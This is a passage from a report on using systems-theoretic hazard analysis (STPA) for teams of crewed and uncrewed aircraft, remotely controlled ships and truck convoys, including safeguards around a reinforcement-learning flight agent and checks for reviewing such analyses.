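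Analysts can use STPA to find such an arrangement before anyone is hurt. They can take the person who would face the board of inquiry, list the constraints the organisation expects that person to keep, and apply the test to each. If the operator fails the test because they have too little time, the organisation has to change the design or knowingly accept that it may blame someone for a turn they could not have ordered soon enough. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) likewise treats human control as dependent on system design, training, staffing and assigned responsibilities, as well as on the operator's strengths and weaknesses.

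STPA cannot determine who should be held accountable for an accident. The natural view that it is unfair to blame a person who lacked authority, feedback or time is a moral judgement that analysts bring to the results. Blame is not necessarily fair when an operator had all three either, because they may still have made an understandable mistake. CAST, the accident investigation method based on the same model, avoids blaming individuals and looks for why an unsafe action appeared reasonable at the time. This helps investigators learn from an accident, but a court still has to decide who is liable.

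The system boundary also limits what an analysis can contribute to such a decision. The harbour analysts left the commander and the developers outside it, so they could show that the operator had too little time, but not whether the commander knew about the slow link or whether the developers could have kept the separation monitor active. To examine those questions, they would have to add both to the control structure and apply the same test to them.

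## What flight tests with crewed and uncrewed aircraft showed

Flight testers usually receive an aircraft whose design is fixed, so unlike designers, they can't move a responsibility from one controller to another. They have to work out what the aircraft might do before they fly it. In July 2023, after applying STPA, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft, under software trained by reinforcement learning. According to Bowers and Thomas, this was the first time machine-learning agents had flown an aircraft from the US military's largest class of drones.

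In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a training algorithm rewards good results and penalises bad ones until the agent learns what to do in each situation. The XQ-58A's agents received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and data on nearby objects. They sent commands for throttle, roll rate and normal load factor, which is roughly how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity.

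The squadron had reason to be cautious because the behaviour of such agents is difficult to explain, these agents had learned in simulation, and separate programmes had developed the agents and the aircraft before anyone combined them.

### Who could control the XQ-58A

The control structure had four people and several pieces of software:

| Controller | Main actions |
|---|---|
| Test conductor | Start or stop a test, order a recovery, keep the aircraft clear of weather and traffic |
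| Chase pilot, in a crewed aircraft | Report weather and nearby aircraft by voice |
| Remote pilot | Fly the aircraft, switch autonomy mode on or off, start a recovery |
| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, disable the agent |
| Agent | Request control, send the three commands, disable itself |
| Flight computer | Consent to the agent's request, cap its commands, cut it off at set limits |

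When the agent stops flying, another program brings roll and pitch to zero, steadies the aircraft at its current speed and then gives control to the remote pilot. This makes the handover gentler for a pilot who was looking elsewhere. But the program seems to receive feedback only about the aircraft's own motion, so it could level the wings on a path towards the chase aircraft, and somebody else has to watch for that.

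The analysts treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the three layers of safeguards around it could cope. First, the aircraft had command limiters and an automatic cut-off. Second, the agent had learned in simulation to respect the limits and would disable itself if it exceeded them. Third, the test procedures specified when the remote pilot should switch the agent off.

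Under a strict black-box assumption, the analysis can't rely on the middle layer, because an agent that could do anything could also fail to disable itself. This standard is severe, but it suits a test squadron because the conclusions stay valid even if the developers retrain the agent the week before the flight, and nobody has to explain how the network works first. However, the analysis can't show which kinds of misbehaviour are likely or how to train a better agent.

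The work took three sessions. The first lasted four days and combined STPA training with an analysis of the aircraft alone. A five-day session added the agent to the analysis, and a two-day session examined the AI in more detail. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with the test team, operators and system experts in the same room.

### Three gaps in the safety arrangements

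The command limiters clipped each command to a minimum and a maximum but did not check combinations of commands. Many aircraft tolerate less load while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so a hard pull and a fast roll can each be acceptable alone but cause damage together. This is the same pattern as an unsafe combination of control actions, except that both actions come from one controller.

The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands. Suppose the cap on roll rate is 60 degrees per second and the agent commands 5 to the left, 10 to the right, 20 to the left and 40 to the right. Every command passes, although the aircraft rocks more violently each time. The analysts recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as excessive single commands.

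The automatic cut-off disabled the agent at set bounds of altitude and airspeed, which testers could not easily change. To check that it worked, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable bounds, they could have set a temporary floor thousands of feet above the real one and descended through it safely. Bowers and Thomas recommend flexible limits and involving testers early in the design. An adjustable limit would need its own analysis, though, because someone could forget to reset it.

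The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on even when the agent was not in control. A pilot who relied on the display might therefore leave the aircraft to the agent when the agent was not controlling it. The recommended fix was an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

In 2024, a team at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre found almost the same flaw in another aircraft. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. An indicator showed that the automatic guidance was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. The operator could order the guidance to take over and wrongly assume that it was flying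 the aircraft.

The designers of both aircraft had given the operator an indicator that showed something slightly different from what the operator needed to know. This is a useful warning for mixed teams, although no crewed aircraft took part in the Dutch programme, and its analysts may have been alert to this kind of flaw because they knew of the XQ-58A work.

### Why some fixes had to be procedures

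The XQ-58A's design was already fixed, so the squadron dealt with some of the gaps by adding or changing test procedures. Bowers and Thomas call such fixes "band-aids", say they tend to be heavy-handed, and recommend using STPA during design instead.

A procedure can be a good substitute when there is time to follow it. For example, the remote pilot could ask the autonomy operator by voice, before each test, whether the agent had control. The same question is much less useful halfway through a manoeuvre. If the pilot is expected to notice a growing oscillation and disable the agent, the analysts have to check that the pilot has enough time and feedback to do so.

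The Dutch team faced similar limits. It examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe. Because the aircraft's configuration was locked, most of its remedies were procedures, including checklist items and training requirements, though the team could still influence the instruments and the operator's displays. The operator was to deal with the misleading indicator by switching modes from manual control and expecting the automation not to take over.

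McCafferty and Bumgardner dropped from their list any unsafe action that depended on several failures or on another unsafe action happening first. For example, they removed a case in which nobody powers up the guidance system before handing it control, because it would also require a wrong start-up, poor communication and an operator with hands off the controls. This rule kept the list manageable, but it would be risky for a mixed team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It would discard many of the cases that STPA-Teaming is meant to find, in which one controller's action is dangerous only because of what another has done.

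The discussions that produced the control diagram were useful in themselves, because they revealed a point on which the documents alone would have been misleading. Members of the team insisted that the flaps did not move when the operator commanded a roll. When they checked the documents, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the command to move the flaps was in the code but had been switched off.

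### What a process model means for a learned controller

An analyst can usually find an ordinary autopilot's process model, such as a stored value for the aircraft's weight, and ask how it might be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues compare a conventional controller's process model to an estimate of the aircraft's state, which is kept separate from the algorithm that chooses the commands.

A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such clear division. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation. In the training method that Hobbs and colleagues assume, one network (the actor) represents the policy and a second (the critic) estimates the expected reward. Neither has to contain a separate value for the distance to the lead that an engineer could inspect and correct.

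Writing that the network "believed" the lead was 300 metres away is therefore only shorthand. Analysts can still look for the kind of mismatch that a wrong process model causes, but they have to look in the network's inputs and training. Suppose a trained network replaced planner A in the harbour team. When the lead stops transmitting, its last reported position may stay in the network's input as if it were current. If the training simulator always supplied a fresh position, training would not have taught the network to discount an old one. The false assumption that the position is always current came from the simulator, and a better sensor on the wingman might not remove its effect.

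A poorly designed reward could also make a network fly dangerously, even with perfect inputs. For example, training might reward the network for reaching its formation position quickly but penalize it only slightly for passing close to the lead. In STPA's terms, this is closer to a flawed control algorithm than to a flawed process model, although the two are hard to separate in a trained network.

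Analysts can draw training as its own control loop, in which developers choose the rewards and simulated situations and get test results as feedback, but few have done so. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and its table lists only two that modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

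Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment. It also divides the network into its layers so analysts can look for causes inside it. They demonstrate it on an emergency braking system for cars. The added loops would help an agent's developers, who can change its training. The division into layers seems less promising for now, because an analyst first has to know what each layer contributes, which often nobody can explain. A test squadron that cannot retrain the agent would gain little from either, which is a good reason for the black-box approach on the XQ-58A.

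### A safety filter around a neural-network wingman

The 2022 Have Leash study examined a flight test that was still being planned, so there was still time to set requirements for the design. The design's run-time filter is meant to keep the neural-network wingman clear of the crewed lead and inside a geofence.

The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. From all the commands that satisfy the safety conditions, it picks the one closest to what the network asked for:

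minimise ‖u_network − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 for every safety margin h

Here u is the command, h is a margin that reaches zero at the edge of the safe region, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

For example, let h be the distance to the lead minus 150 metres, let α(h) be 0.2h, and suppose the wingman can change speed instantly. At 400 metres the margin h is 250 metres, so the wingman may close at up to 50 metres per second. If the network commands 30, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 200 metres the limit is 10, so the filter reduces the command to 10. At 150 metres the limit is zero. A real wingman needs time to slow down, so its margin must also allow for stopping distance.

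A fixed cap like the XQ-58A's would treat 30 metres per second the same at either distance. The filter is better in this respect, but other safeguards are still needed. If its conditions cover only separation and the geofence, it will allow a growing oscillation that violates neither. The separate envelope monitor would have to catch the oscillation once the aircraft exceeded a load or roll-rate limit.

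Of the 86 numbered requirements in the study's appendix, 42 concern what the lead sends to the wingman, 16 concern the filter's output and only 5 concern the network's output. The repeated blocks of requirements mentioned earlier inflate the count of 42. Even so, the requirements place most of the safeguards around the network rather than inside it. One of the 5 requirements on the network's output is that training should penalise violations of the soft constraints and the envelope limits, include the filter, or do both. Two requirements on the envelope monitor add that the network should learn to stay within the envelope limits when its data are noisy.

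Several requirements deal with missing signals and restarts:

- If the network stops sending commands, the filter uses the last one. If there has never been one, it assumes that the aircraft should continue its current manoeuvre.
- If the filter sends nothing, the selector gives control to the safety pilot.
- If someone turns the filter back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead or outside the geofence, the interface warns them first.

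The analysis also led Hobbs and colleagues to consider which part of the system should check new settings. The crew may have to change the geofence in flight, and a new boundary could be so close that no turn would keep the wingman inside it. After some debate, they decided that the interface should check the values before they reach the filter, so that the crew learns of the problem at once. They also recorded a previously unstated assumption that the safety pilot is flying during any such change.

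The plan avoids part of the difficulty that the XQ-58A testers had with their cut-off. In early tests, a ground simulator or a computer model can stand in for the lead aircraft, so the wingman can fly up to the minimum separation with no real aircraft to hit. A scripted controller can also replace the network to trigger the filter deliberately. The study contains requirements but no flights, so those tests must still show whether the filter works on a full-size aircraft.

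### Have Raider, one flight test with two safety plans

An earlier project, Have Raider, allows a more direct comparison between STPA and testers' usual safety planning. In the project, analysed in 2015, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a wingman aircraft that could hold formation by itself, using conventional control software rather than a trained network. Both aircraft had pilots aboard, and the wingman stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. The lead pilot could order it to a new position by pressing a button or by making an agreed manoeuvre, such as rocking the wings.

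Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, explains how the customary safety planning for flight tests arose. In 1977 an A-10 attack aircraft crashed during a gun-firing test at Edwards Air Force Base after gas from the gun ignited and starved both engines of oxygen. The Air Force then required testers to analyse the hazards of each new project. Testers list the hazards specific to the test, with their causes and precautions, and estimate how severe and probable an accident would be. A board of experienced people reviews the result.

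The board's decisions depend a good deal on who sits on it. One safety officer told Montes about a test in which a fighter was to drop two new fuel tanks at once. The officer wanted a plan in case one tank stuck, but the board relied on the contractor's calculation that this was extremely unlikely. One tank did stick, and the team had no procedure for it, but the aircraft landed safely.

For Have Raider, the students wrote the usual safety plan. Montes wrote a second plan using STPA and finished it before reading the students' precautions.

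| | Customary plan | STPA-based plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Possible causes | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Precautions | 13 | 46 |
| Responses once a hazard occurs | 1 | 8 |
| Responses after an accident | None listed separately | 7 |
| Time to prepare | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |

The 3 causes and the 392 unsafe control actions are not comparable, because the students' "aircrew error" is broad enough to cover much of the longer list, and Montes accepts that some entries could be merged. The precautions are a better basis for comparison because a crew can act on them. The students' plan lacked 28 of the 46 precautions.

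Some of the 28 address specific pilot errors. A pilot aboard the wingman typed in a height difference to keep it below the lead, and the panel required one more digit than similar panels on other aircraft. A pilot who forgot the last zero would turn a 600-foot buffer into 60 feet. The STPA-based plan had this pilot read the entry aloud to the safety pilot, who could see it on a second display. The lead pilot also got no clear sign that the wingman had received a request sent by button. A pilot who felt the button click might assume the wingman was already moving away and turn, so the plan called for confirmation by radio.

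The missing confirmation would also matter in service, when nobody would be aboard the wingman to answer the radio. According to Montes, the Air Force's usual deficiency reports suit broken or inadequate components, and a tester might struggle to use one to describe this sort of problem.

The students' plan contained one precaution that the STPA-based plan lacked, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. Montes had set height limits only relative to sea level, although some of the routes passed near mountains. Flying too close to terrain was one of the four hazards listed in the analysis, but setting the right limit required knowledge of the route, which the students had.

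Identifying unsafe control actions took 40 of the 60 hours, writing took 15 and the control structure took 5. Montes estimates that a team that knew the aircraft and had better tools would need about 40 hours, still four times as long as the students took. The comparison covers one project, with a single analyst who was developing the new format and whose committee Leveson chaired. The STPA-based plan was only a demonstration, so there is no evidence of how it would have changed the flights.

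### What eight testers preferred

Montes then asked flight-test professionals at Edwards to compare the two plans. Twelve volunteered and eight completed the survey. Three of those eight had helped write the students' plan. After a one-hour briefing on STPA and half an hour for questions, the participants judged which plan was easier to understand, which was more informative and which would be easier to put into practice.

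Of the eight testers, seven preferred the STPA-based plan on information, seven on practicality and six on ease of understanding. The seven-to-one splits were statistically significant at the 5% level by Montes's chi-square test, but that test is unreliable for so few people. If the testers had no real preference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 7% of the time. On 20 more detailed questions, 19 leaned towards STPA and one was tied, but the answers came from the same eight people.

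The survey also had a built-in bias. Montes wrote one of the plans, told the participants so, and spent most of the session explaining the method behind it. Some participants may have favoured that plan to be helpful. However, the three students did not prefer their own plan on any question, even though people might be expected to favour their own work.

The more experienced testers were less convinced that STPA would be practical. In their detailed answers about practicality, they favoured the customary plan almost as often as the STPA-based one. Respondents objected to the time STPA takes, the difficulty of finding things in a long analysis, and the work managers would have to do to standardise terms and teach the method. They also found the customary hazard sheets easier to brief before a flight and remember during it.

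## Applying the analysis to ships and road convoys

A ship in a busy strait or a lorry on a motorway shares its route with people who don't know about the team, whereas flight testers can close a block of airspace and brief everyone who enters it. Ships and lorries also differ from aircraft in their speed, their spacing and what they can do when nobody is directing them.

### Remotely controlled ships

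The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, distinguishes four degrees of ship autonomy. At the second degree, people elsewhere can control the ship but some crew stay aboard, while at the third nobody is aboard. In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed a second-degree ship with help from five experts, including a former ship's officer.

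In the paper's control structure, a remote centre sends orders to an operator, who enters commands into an interface. The interface passes them to a control system that works the engines and rudder. The control system reports the ship's state to the operator and the centre, and monitors the operator for signs of fatigue. It can also receive commands directly from a shore station, so orders can reach the rudder by two routes. The causes listed in the paper include conflicting commands and an interface that responds to another controller instead of the operator. The paper recommends better protocols for delegating authority but doesn't set any out.

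The analysis covers 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback, and identifies 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's system. Sorted by content, they look like this:

| What the entry concerns | Operator | Ship's system |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed commands | 4 | 4 |
| Messages to nearby ships | 4 | 0 |
| Reports to the remote centre | 3 | 4 |
| Information received late, wrongly or not at all | 2 | 6 |

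Only eight of the 27 are commands to the ship. The eight in the last row are feedback problems, which in STPA normally belong to the search for causes. The remote centre has no entries of its own. Its late, wrong or maliciously altered orders appear only as causes of what others do, so the analysis reveals little about when the centre should intervene.

It is also unclear where the operator sits. The case study assumes a small crew aboard and an operator who takes orders from the centre, but the discussion refers to "onshore operators". Unlike an operator ashore, one on the bridge can look out of the window and can keep steering if the satellite link fails.

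Zhang and colleagues look for human causes by adding the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts these causes into unsafe acts, preconditions, poor supervision and organisational influences. In their example, an operator orders an avoiding turn too late. The precondition is a cluttered display that overloads the operator, the supervisory cause is poor simulator training, and the organisational cause is a policy that puts throughput ahead of managing fatigue.

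Their claim that STPA alone would miss such causes is doubtful, because analysts can put managers in the control structure, and Harrington's prompts were designed for them. HFACS also contributed only eight of the 42 causal factors, of which just one concerned supervision and one the organisation. But the organisational factor, an unfair or unclear division of tasks, was among the three that they linked most often to high-risk actions.

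Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, used a simpler control structure. An operator ashore sends commands through an interface to an autonomous control system, which directs the ship's navigation system. They treated the interface as a separate controller and found 16 unsafe control actions: five by the operator, three by the interface and eight by the autonomous system.

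Analyzing the interface separately revealed some useful cases. The interface may relay an order that was right when the operator gave it but is now out of date. It may also prevent the operator from overriding the automation, so that the ship hits something the operator has already seen.

One of the paper's proposed remedies could cause that second problem. The system would check every operator command and carry it out only if it falls within an acceptable range. If the designers set that range for normal sailing, the check could reject a hard turn needed in an emergency. The paper also calls for operators to confirm information before acting, which takes time. It proposes no constraint for six of its 12 hazards, including loss of control over the ship and failure of the emergency response.

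The study relied on secondary data and worked out loss scenarios for only three of the unsafe actions. Many of its entries for unsafe actions also include a cause, which the STPA handbook advises against. In one, an operator sends no command "due to a lack of timely information".

### Cooperative driving in 2016

Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues had applied STPA to cooperating road vehicles earlier, in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (2016). They analysed a control module that the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm was building for a small electric research car and a Scania truck. The vehicles were due to compete against other universities' entries in merging two convoys and crossing a T-junction while exchanging messages by radio.

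The researchers defined seven hazards and nine control loops, and found 98 unsafe control actions. In one, a supervisory program switches on the cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. This could happen if the radio link and the car's own sensors fail together, leaving the program without reliable data on nearby vehicles.

The team also rated the resulting constraints on the car industry's safety integrity scale. Nearly all received the highest grade, D, because crashes could kill, the situations were common, and the team assumed that nobody could regain control of the vehicle. The design had no backup system and did not rely on the driver to act. Because nearly all the constraints received the same grade, the grades don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

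The analysis improved the design while the team was still changing it, mainly by clarifying which program was responsible for what. But eight of the nine loops were inside the module, and the ninth connected the driver to the supervisory program. Other vehicles appeared only as sources of messages. Oscarsson and colleagues recognised that different companies might build vehicles that have to cooperate, but this structure could not show a conflict between the rules of two vehicles when each vehicle's rules were sensible.

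### A human leader and automated followers

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, propose convoys with a human leader as a step towards driverless freight. They examined 53 major truck accidents in North America and found that human factors were the main contributors. This finding is a stronger reason to automate the followers than to keep a human in front, since followers may copy the leader's mistakes. They argue for a human leader because a person can use judgement in conditions the automation cannot handle.

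Road agencies use the arrangement in a more specialised way, to protect slow-moving roadworks. A truck with a crash cushion follows the working vehicle to absorb the impact of any car that fails to stop. In the version that the Tennessee Department of Transportation examined, the following truck has no driver, and the leader sends it a trail of positions, speeds and headings. This truck is meant to be hit, whereas the air force only accepts that it may lose the harbour wingmen. The truck needs both a minimum and a maximum following distance, because an impact could push it into the workers if it is too close, and cars can pull in between if it is too far back.

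Published hazard analyses of truck convoys mostly use methods other than STPA, and they treat the human leader in different ways. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) assumes that the leader is the most controllable vehicle because a person drives it. This assumption is reasonable for the leader's own faults but less helpful when a follower fails to brake, because the lead driver has no direct control over the follower's brakes. Pezzano (2022), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, includes unexpected disengagement of the convoy as a hazard that starts with the leader.

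The closest recent STPA study, FSQ Experts' *System Theoretic Process Analysis applied to a new mobility concept* (2025), examines a much smaller vehicle, a cargo bike that follows a walking person, such as someone delivering post. The person switches the following mode on and off and otherwise steers the bike by walking. Cameras and other sensors track the person, one program interprets the data, and others plan and carry out the movement.

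The person's unsafe actions came mainly from distraction, such as using a phone or sorting mail, and from not knowing how the bike behaved or what its limits were. The person also lacked feedback about the bike's speed, distance and load. Someone who turns sharply without knowing the bike is heavily loaded could make it lose its cargo.

### Time to take over

The domains differ on four points:

| | Crewed-uncrewed aircraft | Remotely controlled ship | Convoy with a driven leader |
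|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | Seconds | Often minutes | Less than a second in emergency braking |
| Who may give orders | Pilot and remote operator, to the wingmen | Remote centre and crew, to their own ship | Lead driver, often just by driving |
| When the link fails | The aircraft has to keep flying | The ship can slow down, but drifts | The follower can stop, but may block the road |
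| Vehicles outside the team | Few, if the airspace is closed | Nearly always present, with shared rules | Nearly always present, and able to enter the convoy |

Neither ship study gives take-over times, but the formula for the wingman's alert distance shows what would matter. Suppose a ship must stay 1,000 metres from another, they are closing at 15 metres per second, the operator needs 60 seconds to notice and decide, the link takes 1 second, and the ship needs 240 seconds to turn away. These are illustrative figures:

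alert distance = 1,000 + 15 × (60 + 1 + 240) = 5,515 metres

Four more seconds of link delay would add 60 metres, or about 1%, to the ship's alert distance, whereas the same delay raised the harbour wingman's by almost a third. If the ship's operator spends five extra minutes on another vessel, the alert has to come 4,500 metres earlier. Designers of a remote centre would therefore gain more from limiting the number of ships per operator than from a slightly faster link.

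Suppose two trucks in a convoy travel at 25 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and can brake equally hard. If the follower starts to brake *t* seconds after the leader, the gap shrinks by 25*t* metres, so the trucks collide if the delay is more than 0.6 seconds. No remote operator could take over that quickly, and neither could a person in the follower who first had to notice the problem.

A human backup can correct only some of a vehicle's errors. RAND, a research organisation, considered army convoys in which a soldier sits at the wheel of each following truck to monitor it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020). The soldier could correct a wrong turn, but the automation would have to keep the truck from hitting the one ahead. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues argue in *How to ensure control of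 cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (2021) that naming a responsible driver does not solve the problem either.

### Orders, rules and movements

The remote centre has no authority over the crewed ships around its own. Both sides must follow the international collision regulations, which specify, for example, which of two crossing vessels gives way. They can also talk by radio. They coordinate as peers, with no prior agreement beyond the general rules.

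Zhang and colleagues treat messages to nearby ships as control actions, although strictly they are information, since the other captain need not obey. Treating them as control actions is useful in practice because it makes the analysts ask what happens if a message is missing, wrong, late or cut short.

On the road, a leader can give an order without meaning to. If a person walking ahead of the cargo bike steps aside to greet a customer, the bike may treat this as a change of route. Two of FSQ Experts' intermediate control diagrams include a waiting mode, which would let the person move without the bike following. Analysts who look only for explicit commands might not notice that the design needs this mode.

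The case is harder when the lead driver swerves around debris. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy Truck Platooning Systems* (Svenson, 2021) considers this kind of evasive steering. If the follower copies the swerve, it may hit a car that has since pulled alongside, but if it continues straight, it may hit the debris. The follower needs information about why the leader turned as well as where it went, much like an operator who takes over a wingman in the middle of a turn.

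The leader's decisions also have to suit vehicles that arrive later. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) notes that the lead driver can no longer decide from the lead truck's perspective alone. INCOSE (2023), the systems engineering association, lists a convoy too long for its leader to control safely as a hazard. With ten trucks, each 16 metres long and 15 metres apart, the front of the last truck is 279 metres behind the front of the first. At 10 metres per second, the last truck reaches a junction 28 seconds after the leader, and the gap in traffic that the leader used may have closed by then.

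### When the link fails

Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, a ship or road vehicle that loses its link can stop and wait, but stopping is not necessarily safe.

In December 2025, a power cut and a disruption to wireless communication in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at several junctions, blocking traffic. In response, *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) analyses fleets that remote operators supervise. The losses it considers include congestion and blocking the emergency services as well as crashes. A stopped taxi can contribute to a death by blocking an ambulance.

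They call actions that cause congestion "inadequate" rather than unsafe, and present this as an extension of STAMP. The new label is probably unnecessary because STPA already covers losses other than injury.

Their distinction between wireless and visual monitoring is more useful. Remote operators see a junction through the vehicles' cameras, but the images travel over the same wireless network as the commands. An analyst who drew the cameras and the status messages as separate sources of feedback might count one as a backup for the other, although a network failure would remove both. A power cut can also switch off the traffic lights just as many vehicles request help, which overloads the operators who are still connected.

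Pimentel and Guska want each vehicle to have fallback rules for when a reply does not arrive, and the fleet to negotiate junctions collectively. Vehicles would have to communicate directly to negotiate when the wider network is down, so analysts would have to check which equipment the direct links share with that network.

A ship that stops its engines avoids some of these problems but drifts with wind and current, perhaps towards rocks or into a shipping lane. Hasbullah and Theotokatos recommend backup systems that start automatically. If the operator ashore regains contact after the backup has changed the ship's course, the interface also has to prevent old commands from reaching the ship.

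### Vehicles that nobody on the team controls

Pimentel and Guska separate the fleet from everything else at the junction, which the team can monitor but not control. Analysts can write constraints on how the fleet responds to a reckless driver, but not on how that driver behaves.

Some outsiders enter the formation. Svenson includes a motorcycle that cuts in between two trucks. Suppose a car does the same and then brakes. The leader's messages correctly report that the leader is not braking, while the follower's sensors correctly detect that the car is. A follower that gives priority to the radio will hit the car. In the 2016 study's example, the radio and the sensors both failed, but here both work, and designers have to specify which takes precedence.

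People outside the team may also misread it. Drivers passing roadworks have to recognise that two separated trucks belong together, which is one reason Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied them in *A Simulation Study of Passing Drivers’ Responses to the Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator System in Road Maintenance*. The analysis should include these drivers' behaviour because protecting the workers depends partly on it.

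Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their method to mixed traffic by modelling crewed ships as interacting agents, but have not yet done so. Analysts could also adapt the search for unsafe combinations by treating the crewed ship as one of the controllers. One such combination might be both ships turning towards the same side. Any resulting constraint would apply only to the remotely controlled ship, so it would have to allow for the crewed ship turning either way.

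### What carries over from aviation

Confusion about who or what is in control carries over well. The remote pilot of the XQ-58A could not tell whether the agent was flying, and a ship's operator may not know that the interface is taking commands from somebody else. Overload also carries over. Zhang and colleagues and Pimentel and Guska list it as a cause, and Stensrud and colleagues saw it in drone operators. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts who use the same method ask similar questions. The drone course and the San Francisco blackout are stronger evidence because they involved real operations.

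The test of authority, feedback and time also applies in all three domains, but the alert distances and reaction times do not transfer.

Lessons about remote operation seem to transfer more easily between air and sea. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch (2025) examines the crash of WK050, an uncrewed aircraft, for lessons that could help ship operators. Remote operators of aircraft and ships both lack physical cues such as motion and depend on what the system shows them. The driver of a convoy's lead truck still feels the road, but only through that truck.

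Procedural fixes work less well with the public. The XQ-58A's testers could add a radio call before each test because trained people would make it. Someone who walks ahead of a cargo bike while sorting mail will probably not follow a checklist, so designers have to build more of the protection into the bike.

Military teams also have the advantage that one air force can specify how its aircraft cooperate. A report from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, points out that cooperating road vehicles generally have separate owners and operators, and that each manufacturer's analysis of its own product cannot guarantee the safety of the combined system. If two makes of truck respond differently to a lost message, the convoy could crash even if each maker's STPA is sound. Somebody would need the authority to analyse both designs together and require one of the makers to change its design.

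## Judging whether an analysis is complete and worth its cost

The person with the authority to demand a design change must often decide whether to accept, reject or send back a finished analysis by people they have never worked with. No reviewer can prove that the analysis is complete, because analysts can cover all four types of unsafe control action and still miss a context. But a reviewer can find many of the gaps that careful analysts would not have left, without repeating the work.

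### Five checks, in order

The reviewer checks traceability first because the other checks depend on it. The reviewer picks a few constraints and follows each one up to a loss, then picks a loss and follows it down to the constraints that should prevent it. The reference numbers in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, the British study of electric air taxis, make this easy. For example, "UCA(Ph1)-18.2.1-RQ9" stands for the take-off phase, control action 18, the second type of unsafe action, the first entry of that type, and the ninth requirement derived from it. A constraint that leads up to no loss may be a feature that someone wanted for reasons other than safety. A hazard with no constraint below it is a more serious problem, and Hasbullah and Theotokatos's ship study had six such hazards.

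The air-taxi analysts linked unsafe actions directly to losses, without listing hazards, partly because experts who did not know STPA found this easier to follow. Leaving out hazards would make a mixed team's analysis harder to review. In the harbour example, H-1 groups every way two aircraft can come within 150 metres of each other, so a reviewer can read those entries together and check whether the constraints cover them.

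Next, the reviewer lists every control action in the diagram and looks for an entry under each type of unsafe control action. The air-taxi analysts used seven types because they split three of the usual four, separating "too early" from "too late", for example. Sorting their entries by action and type would show any blanks. A blank may be correct, since a single command such as a takeover has no duration, but the analysts should give the reason. If they listed many omissions and hardly any timing errors, they probably wrote down what was easiest to think of. Contexts such as "when it is dangerous to do so" are also a bad sign.

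The reviewer can then redo a random sample of the entries. If one entry in five is faulty, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one faulty entry. If only one in fifty is faulty, the chance falls to 18%. Finding no faults in a sample of ten is therefore much better evidence that the analysis isn't poor than that it is excellent.

For a mixed team, the third check is whether the contexts include changes of role. Dividing the mission into phases does not guarantee this. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) lists five phases for the air taxis, each with its own control structure: regulatory preparation, operational preparation, take-off, cruise, and descent and landing. Analysts could examine all five diagrams thoroughly and never ask what happens while one controller is passing an aircraft to the next. In the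 harbour case, the reviewer could look in each row of the table of who may issue which command for an entry about the moment when that authority transfers. If every context would fit a flight on which the planners steered the wingmen throughout, the analysts have left out the takeover.

Assumptions are harder to check because the most dangerous ones are those nobody wrote down. A reviewer can help find them by taking any number in a constraint and asking what it depends on. For example, the 390-metre alert distance assumes a link delay of 1 second. If the documents don't state that delay, the analysis has a gap. "Operators receive adequate training" is nearly useless as a recorded assumption because no measurement could contradict it. The reviewer should also find out who checked the results. In the air-taxi study, one person sometimes reviewed the unsafe actions and scenarios for a whole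 organisation, and the analysts acknowledge that those results reflect one individual's viewpoint.

Finally, the reviewer compares the analysis with the current design. A quick test is whether the analysis covers the changes the analysts themselves recommended. For example, if they proposed a command to switch off the separation monitor, that command should now appear in the table of unsafe actions. An analysis with no revisions is also suspicious, because Leveson and Thomas expect the later steps to expose mistakes in the earlier ones. The analysts may have written everything at the end to satisfy a contract.

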